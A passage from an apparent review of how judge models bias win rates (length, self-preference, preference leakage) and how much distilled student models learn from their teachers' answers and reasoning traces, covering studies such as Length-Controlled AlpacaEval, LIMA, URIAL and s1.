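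A judge's preference for longer answers matters for distillation because student models copy the length of their teacher's answers. It particularly affects AlpacaEval, the test behind many of the win rates in this field. In its second version, GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers and judges other models against them. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to be concise lowered its win rate against its own normal answers from 50% to 22.9%, and asking for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

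Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a formula to the judge's past verdicts that predicts the chance that model $m$ beats the baseline $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \mathrm{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

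The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The $\theta$ terms represent the general difference between the two models, and the last term represents how hard the instruction is. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge reacts to length. The tanh function keeps very large differences in length from counting for much more than moderate ones.

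To correct a score, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, but its longer answers add 0.6 to the sum. The judge will prefer it about 65% of the time. Without the length term, the sum is zero and the corrected win rate is 50%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% when it was asked for shorter or longer answers. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

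If a model gives longer answers to some questions because it has more useful things to say, the correction treats part of that advantage as bias. It also doesn't adjust for tone, layout or the judge's relation to the model, although Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers could add terms for other biases.

### Self-preference and preference leakage

A judge model can be biased by its relation to the models it scores. In self-preference, the judge favours its own responses more than their quality warrants. In preference leakage, it favours responses written by a student model whose teacher was the judge or a related model.

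Early evidence that models favour their own answers was inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude's was 25% higher when Claude was. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers had too little data to decide whether the bias was real.

Dubois and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Mistral Large gave its own answers a 45.5% win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave them 32.7%. But Mistral Large also rated GPT-3.5 about 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did, so most of the 13-point difference may not have come from Mistral Large favoring its own answers. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order.

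Preference leakage is harder to notice, because the judge's name doesn't appear among the models being compared. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define it by comparing two equally capable judges, $J$, which is related to the student's teacher, and $J'$, which isn't. Leakage occurs if

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[s_J(y \mid x)\big] > \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[s_{J'}(y \mid x)\big],$$

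where $y$ is the student's response to prompt $x$ and $s$ is the judge's score. The extra credit must come from superficial features that the student picked up from its teacher, such as style, format or wording. The inequality can't show this by itself, since a judge that is generous to every model would also satisfy it.

A judge and a teacher can be related in three ways. They can be the same model. One can descend from the other, through further training or by learning from its outputs. Or they can belong to the same family, like two versions of GPT.

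### The preference leakage experiment

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They then trained Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, using the base versions to avoid any influence from earlier assistant training. All three teachers judged the resulting students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, comparing each student with the others trained from the same base model.

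The preference leakage score measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the judge. For students A and B, let $w_{AA}$ be A's win rate when A's teacher judges and $w_{AB}$ its win rate when B's teacher judges. With $\bar{w}_A$ as the average of the two, and the same notation for B, the score is

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA} - \bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_{BB} - \bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right).$$

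Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other's teacher does. Each student's average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so the score is 20%. In this example, switching the judge also changes each win rate by 20 percentage points.

On AlpacaEval 2, a Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers beat one trained on Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but in only 36.8% when Gemini was. The preference leakage score, which measures how much judges favor models trained on their own answers, was 18.4%. A developer's choice of judge would therefore have decided which model won.

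The table gives average scores over the two benchmarks, including pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later:

| Pair of teacher-judges | Mistral 7B students, % | Qwen2.5 14B students, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
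| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

Four of the six pairs had clear leakage and two had essentially none. A score near zero means only that the two judges agreed about their students, which could be because both were fair or because they had the same preferences. When three people compared answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions, their verdicts suggested that Gemini was the most biased towards its own students and Llama the least.

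The exact size of the effect is less certain than the overall pattern. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the Arena-Hard score for the Mistral models taught by GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%, but slightly lowered their AlpacaEval 2 score, from 18.4% to 16.5%.

### How the relation and the training matter

Li and colleagues next varied how closely the judges were related to the teachers, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

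| Relation of judge to teacher | How the researchers set it up | Average score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | The teacher judges | 23.6 |
| Inheritance, same prompts | A model trained on the judge's answers teaches a new student | 19.3 |
| Inheritance, different prompts | As above, but the new student's data uses other prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge | 8.9 |
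| Same family, different series | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judge | 2.8 |

The inheritance results are the most troubling for public datasets. The final student kept most of the advantage even though it was not trained on any answers written by the judge. A developer could therefore use an open model as the teacher, choose a judge from another company, and still have leakage because the open model was trained on that company's outputs.

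The family results are harder to interpret because the older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were probably also less accurate, and random verdicts would push all the win rates towards 50% and the score towards zero. Vicuna learned from ChatGPT and was judged by GPT-4, so the family rows are the closest match to its case. They suggest a much smaller bias than if ChatGPT had been the judge.

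The form of training mattered too. The 23.6% came from SFT. In another version, the researchers first trained a model on human-written data, then had the teachers pick the better of two responses to each prompt. The model learned from these choices by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the score fell to 5.2%. When a model was only shown four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, instead of being trained on them, the score was −2.7%. Leakage seems to depend mainly on training the student to reproduce the teacher's text.

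Diluting the teacher's answers with human-written or other models' answers also helped, but only gradually. The score rose with the teacher's share of the mixture, which ranged from 10% to 70%, and there was no safe threshold.

The evidence that leakage distorts real leaderboards is weak. Li and colleagues compared the ranks of three Vicuna models on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model judges, with their ranks on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. They ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2, or four places in total across the three models. The two leaderboards also use different prompts, and the paper doesn't show how far the ranks of unrelated models differ between them.

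### What the judge responds to

If leakage comes from superficial features, removing them should reduce it. Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the students' responses to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

| Responses | GPT-4o and Gemini, % | Llama and Gemini, % | GPT-4o and Llama, % |
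|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording changed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Removing style cut the score by about half for the first pair, but by less than a quarter for the second. Some of the reduction may have occurred because one model, Qwen, rewrote all the responses, which would make them more alike. The experiment had no control in which Qwen rewrote the text without removing a particular feature.

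The judges didn't seem to recognise their own students' responses. When asked to identify them, they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, about as good as guessing or worse. But a small text classifier, trained on examples from the three students, identified the source of a response 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 33%, so the responses did carry detectable traces of their teachers. Such traces could affect a judge's scores even if it can't identify their source.

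Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on tasks such as writing and programming, which can have more than one good answer. This also suggests that judges rely on their own preferences when a question doesn't determine which response is right.

### Could the favoured student simply be better?

A judge model may be right to prefer its own student. If GPT-4o is a better teacher than Gemini, GPT-4o's student should be better than Gemini's, and a GPT-4o judge that ranks it higher isn't biased.

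The preference leakage score accounts for the simplest version of this objection. If GPT-4o's student is better and both judges detect this, it might win 70% of comparisons under either judge, and the score would be zero. The score is high only if the two judges disagree about the same responses, each favouring its own student.

Disagreement between judges isn't necessarily favouritism. One teacher model might rate detailed answers higher while another rates brief ones higher, and each would train its student to write in the style it rates higher. Both judges would then be applying their own standards consistently, and the scores wouldn't show which standard users share.

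A teacher and its student can also make the same mistakes. If the teacher passed on the wrong capital for Tanzania, it will later mark the student's answer correct. This inflates the student's score, and removing the student's style wouldn't correct it.

A closely related question is whether models favor their own answers when acting as judges. Earlier studies counted how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong. But a model's wrong answers come disproportionately from questions it finds hard, so it may also struggle to judge other answers to them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) added a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

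When Gemma 2 27B had answered an MMLU question wrongly, it gave its own answer an average 43.2% chance of being the better one, only 0.9 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The 19.3-point gap is better evidence of self-preference, although it comes from only 50 questions.

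Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About a fifth remained on AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts and about a third on TruthfulQA, but the correct verdicts there came from a majority vote of three other models, not from people.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers of similar quality in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and treated two answers as equal if their scores were within 0.25 points out of 10. They measured how often each model chose its own answer in both orders, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer in comparable pairs written by other models.

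Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time, against 42.2%. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge favours its own answers, or correct every judge by the same amount. Yang and colleagues note that their measure doesn't separate self-preference from a preference for models of the same family, so some of the effect could be closer to leakage.

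Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the comparison completely in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then scored all the selections, including their own, out of 7. The models had distinctive tastes, but they hadn't written any of the text. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the models no longer favored their own selections when they weren't told who had made them.

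The judges' preference for their own work returned when labels were added. They gave an average of 4.9 to a selection labelled as their own and 4.5 to one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Anyone using a judge should therefore hide the models' names, including any within the responses, since a student trained on ChatGPT's conversations may introduce itself as ChatGPT.

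These studies weaken the idea that judges generally recognise and favour their own outputs, but none of them tests preference leakage. The leakage experiment doesn't depend on recognition, and uncertainty alone would be unlikely to produce large positive scores, because it should not push judges in opposite directions. Shared preferences and shared mistakes remain possible explanations. To separate them, researchers could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control by comparing a judge's verdicts on its student's wrong answers with its verdicts on equally wrong answers from an unrelated student.

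### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose a judge unrelated to any of the teachers, but developers can't always tell which models qualify. Companies rarely publish their training data, and the inheritance results show that the bias can pass through an intermediate model. Even an unrelated judge has its own preferences, which may happen to favor one of the students.

Using several judges reduces each one's influence. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes a panel of diverse models and compares judges by how closely their verdicts match the human votes from Chatbot Arena. If one judge in a panel of three inflates a student's win rate by 20 points and the others are neutral, the average is about 7 points too high. But if all three learned from the same company's outputs, the panel may be no better than a single judge.

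Human labels don't depend on a judge related to either model's teacher. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and a confident style can mislead human raters too. A practical compromise is to collect human verdicts on a few hundred comparisons and use them to check the model judge.

Developers don't need a judge for tasks with checkable answers. Such tasks leave out most of what people ask a chat model to write, but a large gain on a judged test with no gain on checkable tasks is a reason for suspicion.

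Other remedies try to correct the judge itself. Li and colleagues tested several with GPT-4 as the judge, using comparisons that people had already labelled. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response minus the rate at which it wrongly chose the other model's. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model's response in 30 of 100 cases where people preferred the other model's. In another 100 cases, people preferred the related model's response, and GPT-4 wrongly chose the other model's in 12. The error bias would be 18 points. A judge with equal error rates would score zero.

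| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge about bias | 18.3 |
| Asking it to reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text | 18.7 |
| One overall calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration by context | 7.3 |

Only the last method helped much. It requires a separate set of comparisons similar to those in the test, which it uses to estimate the judge's bias and adjust each verdict. Paraphrasing made no useful difference, although removing style had reduced leakage in the earlier experiment.

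It isn't entirely clear which bias the table measures. The main text describes comparisons in which one response came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. According to an appendix, GPT-4 itself wrote the other response, in which case the table would measure self-preference more than leakage.

Two methods of reducing self-preference had mixed results. Yang and colleagues had each judge pick the better response separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by 31.5% on average. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) changed the internal activity of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, while it compared news summaries. The most effective versions of this change reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified choices of its own summary, but one of them also reversed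 93% of its justified ones. A warning in the prompt reversed none of the unjustified choices. Changing a judge's internal activity also requires access to its weights, which companies don't release for models like GPT-4.

### What a fair report should disclose

A paper that uses a judge model should name the exact version of the judge and of every model that wrote, rewrote, rated or filtered the training data. It should state what share of the responses each model wrote and any known relation between these models and the judge. It should also say whether the researchers used the same judge to choose between versions of their method, as Humpback's researchers did with GPT-4.

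The report should also give the judge's instructions, how ties and answer order were handled, the average length of the responses, and win rates before and after any length correction. Publishing the responses would let others rescore them with a different judge.

The most useful addition is a second set of verdicts on the same responses, from people or an unrelated judge model. If the ranking changes, the paper should report both results. When scores are close, the choice of judge can decide the conclusion. With GPT-4 as the judge, Humpback 65B scored 2.6 points below WizardLM 13B on AlpacaEval. WizardLM was trained on ChatGPT outputs, so even a small bias toward models taught by GPT-4's own family could account for the gap.

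## Does a student learn its teacher's abilities or only its style?

Student models trained on a chat model's answers soon sound like it, and both people and judge models may rate them higher for it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found a large gap between how good such students looked and what they could do. Later experiments with longer, more detailed training data have overturned part of their conclusion.

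### High ratings, flat benchmarks

The researchers trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and versions of LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 answers from a public collection and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on the messaging service Discord.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. This figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. The researchers had left out coding and non-English prompts because crowd workers couldn't reliably check them. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern as the crowd workers'.

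The students' benchmark accuracy didn't match their ratings. Their scores on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a set of factual questions) stayed flat or fell when they were trained on more ChatGPT data.

The students did learn ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the student with the most data 81%, and ChatGPT, when sampled a second time, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example about reinforcement learning, the student copied ChatGPT's layout of an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation was completely wrong, which a crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily have missed.

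### The narrow dataset that worked

Gudibande and colleagues also made a dataset for one task. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones, with answers of only a few words.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B on Natural Questions | LLaMA 13B on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

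ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow data closed 7 of the 11 points between the larger LLaMA model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific behaviour is much more feasible than copying everything ChatGPT can do.

The format of the answers may explain much of this table. The benchmark counts only exact matches, so a student that gives the right fact in a chatty sentence can still score nothing. Training on the narrow data taught the students the short format that the benchmark requires. That data can't have contained more than a small part of the facts in the test, so the students probably answered many of the extra questions using facts LLaMA had already learned.

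Larger base models, by contrast, improved both ratings and benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should build better base models, because matching ChatGPT by imitation would take an "unwieldy amount" of data. They saw fine-tuning mainly as a way to get a model to use knowledge it already has.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) generalized this view in *LIMA*, a paper from the same month. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

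"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and learns mainly a style of answering from fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts but kept the answers in the consistent style of a helpful assistant.

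Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five others on 300 prompts. They rated its answers as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and text-davinci-003's in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of Alpaca with the same base model, although Alpaca had 52 times as many training examples.

The comparison with Alpaca shows that 52,000 examples can be worse than 1,000, but it doesn't explain why. Alpaca's training answers were short and often wrong, so the two datasets differed in answer length and quality as well as size. In a separate test with LLaMA 7B, Zhou and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and found that filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the helpfulness ratings ChatGPT gave the model by half a point out of 6.

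The evidence is also narrower than the hypothesis, because almost all of it consists of preferences between chat answers, which reveal little about the skills other tasks require.

### Assistants without instruction data

If tuning mostly selects a format, it should change few of a model's word choices. To test this, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 Chat answer 1,000 instructions. At each position, they gave the base model the instruction and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens it ranked much lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or parts of refusals.

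This overlap makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues an answer that the chat model began. A few tokens can also matter a great deal. In a 200-token solution to a maths problem, a base model might match the chat model on 199 tokens and still get the answer wrong because it differs on one digit.

Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, gives a base model a prompt of about 1,000 tokens containing general instructions and three worked examples in the style of ChatGPT. On their own test, GPT models scored URIAL's answers higher than those of some tuned models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench with more models:

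| Base model | Lin's test, out of 5: URIAL | Lin's test, out of 5: tuned version | MT-Bench, out of 10: URIAL | MT-Bench, out of 10: tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama 3 8B | – | – | 5.75 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3 70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |

URIAL came close to the tuned versions of two older models but fell far behind the tuned versions of Llama 3. Much of the gap was in the second turn of each conversation, where Llama 3 70B scored 5.09 with URIAL and 8.51 after tuning. URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. Adding a second turn to them raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

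Zhao and colleagues also found that the examples contributed less than they had seemed to. With URIAL's settings, which always choose the most likely token and penalise repetition, the base version of a later Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn without any examples. Adding URIAL's prompt raised the score only to 7.00.

Another approach is to train on responses without their instructions. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on LIMA's examples with the user's turn left blank. The resulting model won 43.3% of comparisons against a model trained on the full examples, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar method that also removes the marker for the user's turn.

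A base model therefore seems able to match responses to instructions fairly well. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probability that Llama 2 7B gave to the right response with the probability it gave to a response to some other instruction. The base model gave the right response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the tuned model did so 77.4% of the time. But before tuning, both responses may be so unlikely that the model never writes either.

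Crude changes were enough to bring out some of this behaviour. A model trained only on poems could also write other things on request, with a win rate of 22.9% against the fully tuned model, but training on chess games had no such effect. Hewitt and colleagues got a win rate of 24.4% without any training, by applying three rules to the base model's probabilities. The rules made ending the answer gradually more likely, penalised repeated tokens and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

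Text from earlier assistants in the pretraining data could explain some of these results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiment with an early OLMo model, whose developers hadn't deliberately included instruction data in pretraining, and got almost the same win rate, 43.7%.

### Where a thousand examples aren't enough

These experiments mostly used chat prompts and judge models. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) measured accuracy instead. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples for maths, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task.

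GPT-4o sorted the models' mistakes by type. After training on about 100 examples, the models had mostly stopped making formatting errors, but reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall with more data.

In one comparison, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA model answered 14.7% correctly and the maths model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the maths model's in 0.24%. Evidently, a model can have a much higher win rate than another that is three times as accurate. Gudibande and colleagues had found the same problem with crowd workers.

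*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested a stricter version of the hypothesis by changing only a base model's last layer, which turns its internal activity into token probabilities. The modified model reproduced most of a tuned model's safety behaviour but scored lower than the tuned model on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Neither result shows that the models learned to reason during fine-tuning. Training might have made an existing skill more reliable, a possibility Raghavendra and colleagues allow for. The dispute is partly about what "superficial" means, since the original hypothesis doesn't specify how well a model should perform after a small amount of tuning.

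Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that makes this explicit. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

$P$ is a computer program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any prompt, training data or new weights it contains. A low value means the model needs little extra information to reach the score. The hypothesis is that pretraining makes many otherwise complex tasks simple in this sense. Nobody can compute the minimum exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs, whose lengths are upper limits on it.

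None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% on GSM8K with plain prompts, but a program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. That is too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so nearly all the ability must already have been in the pretrained model.

Other results fit the critics' view better. The best GSM8K score the researchers could get from the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was 58.4%, which took a program of about 6 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, the same model reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly helped. Post-training made high scores much easier to reach and probably also raised the highest achievable score. Part of that rise may be due to GSM8K's training problems, which were included in the post-training data.

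### Explanations and reasoning traces

In 2023, most students learned from a chat model's fairly short answers to general requests. Later projects had the teacher write out its reasoning. An early example was Microsoft's Orca, which *TraceForge* (2026) describes as learning from larger models' explanations.

The jogging problem that Humpback got wrong illustrates why explanations might help. If the training answer is only "8 miles per hour", the student has one number to copy. If the answer explains that the man ran 6 miles in 45 minutes, or 0.75 hours, and that 6 divided by 0.75 is 8, the student trains on each step. It can then write similar steps for a new problem before answering.

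Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, take this much further. They write long traces in which they try approaches, check results and correct mistakes. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with smaller students that it had trained on about 800,000 examples using only SFT. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used just 1,000 examples, with traces from a Gemini model. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used 1.2 million to train OpenThinker3. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a high-school maths competition, and on two larger tests, MATH500 (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions).

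| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024, % | MATH500, % | GPQA Diamond, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 32B, trained from it | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | – | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | – | 15.0 | 70.8 | 24.6 |
| R1's 7B student | 800,000 | 51.3 | 88.0 | 33.2 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 90.0 | 53.7 |

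A change of tone can't explain gains this large, and the tests have fixed answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge model's preferences. s1's gain on AIME is only seven of 30 problems, but it also improved on MATH500. On AIME 2025, which Guha and colleagues held out until they had finished designing the dataset, OpenThinker3 scored 53.3%, compared with 8.0% for its starting model.

Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1's AIME score further, to 56.7%, by changing how they used the model. Whenever it tried to stop reasoning, they removed the end marker and added the word "Wait", which often led it to recheck its work.

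### How many traces does it take?

Muennighoff and colleagues chose their 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029. They favoured varied questions with long traces and left out most that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve. Training on a random 1,000 from the pool gave 36.7% on AIME, four problems fewer than training on the selected set. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, only one problem more than the selected set. *LIMO* (2025) reported similar results after training on 817 examples, with 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH.

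In the *OpenThoughts* experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student scored higher as Guha and colleagues increased the dataset from 316 examples to 31,600. The final dataset was almost 40 times larger still. It gave better results than the LIMO data or an updated version of the s1 data when they trained the same small model on each.

Model size probably accounts for some of the difference. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved 84% of MATH500 before s1's training, so it may have needed only to learn to reason for longer, while a smaller model has more to learn. But s1 had not reached the limit for its size, since R1's 32-billion-parameter student did much better with 800 times as many examples.

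The traces don't have to be correct. In s1's dataset, a judge model marked only 53.6% of the solutions as correct. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping everything. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, although R1 scored higher on several of the tests. Students seem to learn a way of working from the traces more than particular solutions.

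Newer work, however, suggests that the traces need to be complete. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a student trained to carry out tasks on websites. The student completed 41.5% of the tasks on the WebArena test when its training data included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6% without it. Cutting each piece of reasoning short may have been worse than removing it, because the student learned to stop partway through its own reasoning.

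In the same project, giving the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, a larger thinking budget lowered the student's score to 24.4%. The paper suggests this happened because the teacher did more of its reasoning out of sight and wrote only a summary.

### Did the traces add ability or draw it out?

Muennighoff and colleagues think their model had already seen a great deal of reasoning in pretraining, and that training on the 1,000 examples "just activates" the resulting ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation for the s1 result. It would be odd if a model learned competition maths from only 1,000 solutions, especially when nearly half of them were wrong.

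But s1 started from Qwen2.5 32B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. Even if the ability was there before s1's fine-tuning, the experiment can't show whether it came from pretraining or from Qwen's own instruction data.

One way to look for hidden ability is to let the starting model try many times. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

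$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that answers a question correctly only 2% of the time has a 73% chance of getting it right at least once in 64 attempts. Training that raised its success rate to 60% would be very useful, but it would make an existing ability more reliable rather than create a new one.

Muennighoff and colleagues sampled the starting model up to 64 times per problem and took a majority vote, which still scored below s1. This doesn't settle the question, because a correct answer that appears only rarely loses the vote. The relevant figure is the share of problems for which the correct answer appeared at least once, with a check that it came from sound reasoning rather than a lucky guess.

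A more decisive experiment would start with a base model whose pretraining data is public and contains no reasoning traces. Researchers would sample many solutions from it for a set of training questions and keep the correct ones. They would train one copy of the model on those solutions and another on the teacher's solutions to the same questions. They would test both copies on problems that the base model had failed to solve in, say, 1,000 attempts each. If both copies improved equally, the teacher's traces would have added little beyond what the model could already produce. If only the copy trained on the teacher's traces solved the test problems, it would have learned something from the teacher.

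The style of the traces would also need controlling, because a student may find its teacher's way of writing hard to learn from. *TraceForge*, from October 2026, keeps the teacher's answer fixed and trains a generator to write a new trace for it in the style of the student's model family. The paper also reports that students sometimes learned more from traces reconstructed by an earlier method, Trace Inversion, than from the originals, though the method did less well on coding. If students can learn more from a rewritten trace than from the teacher's own, a mismatch in style may explain some of what looks like a limit on their ability.

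### How much of the 2023 conclusion survives?

The warning about evaluation has held up best. Raghavendra and colleagues found the same gap between ratings and accuracy a year later, with a newer model and a different judge. Later work has also given little reason to expect general chat data to improve a student's maths or factual knowledge.

Later results also support the emphasis on base models. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, models that started out better at a task stayed ahead after fine-tuning, and larger models gained more from additional data. The s1 result depended on a far stronger starting model than any Gudibande and colleagues had.

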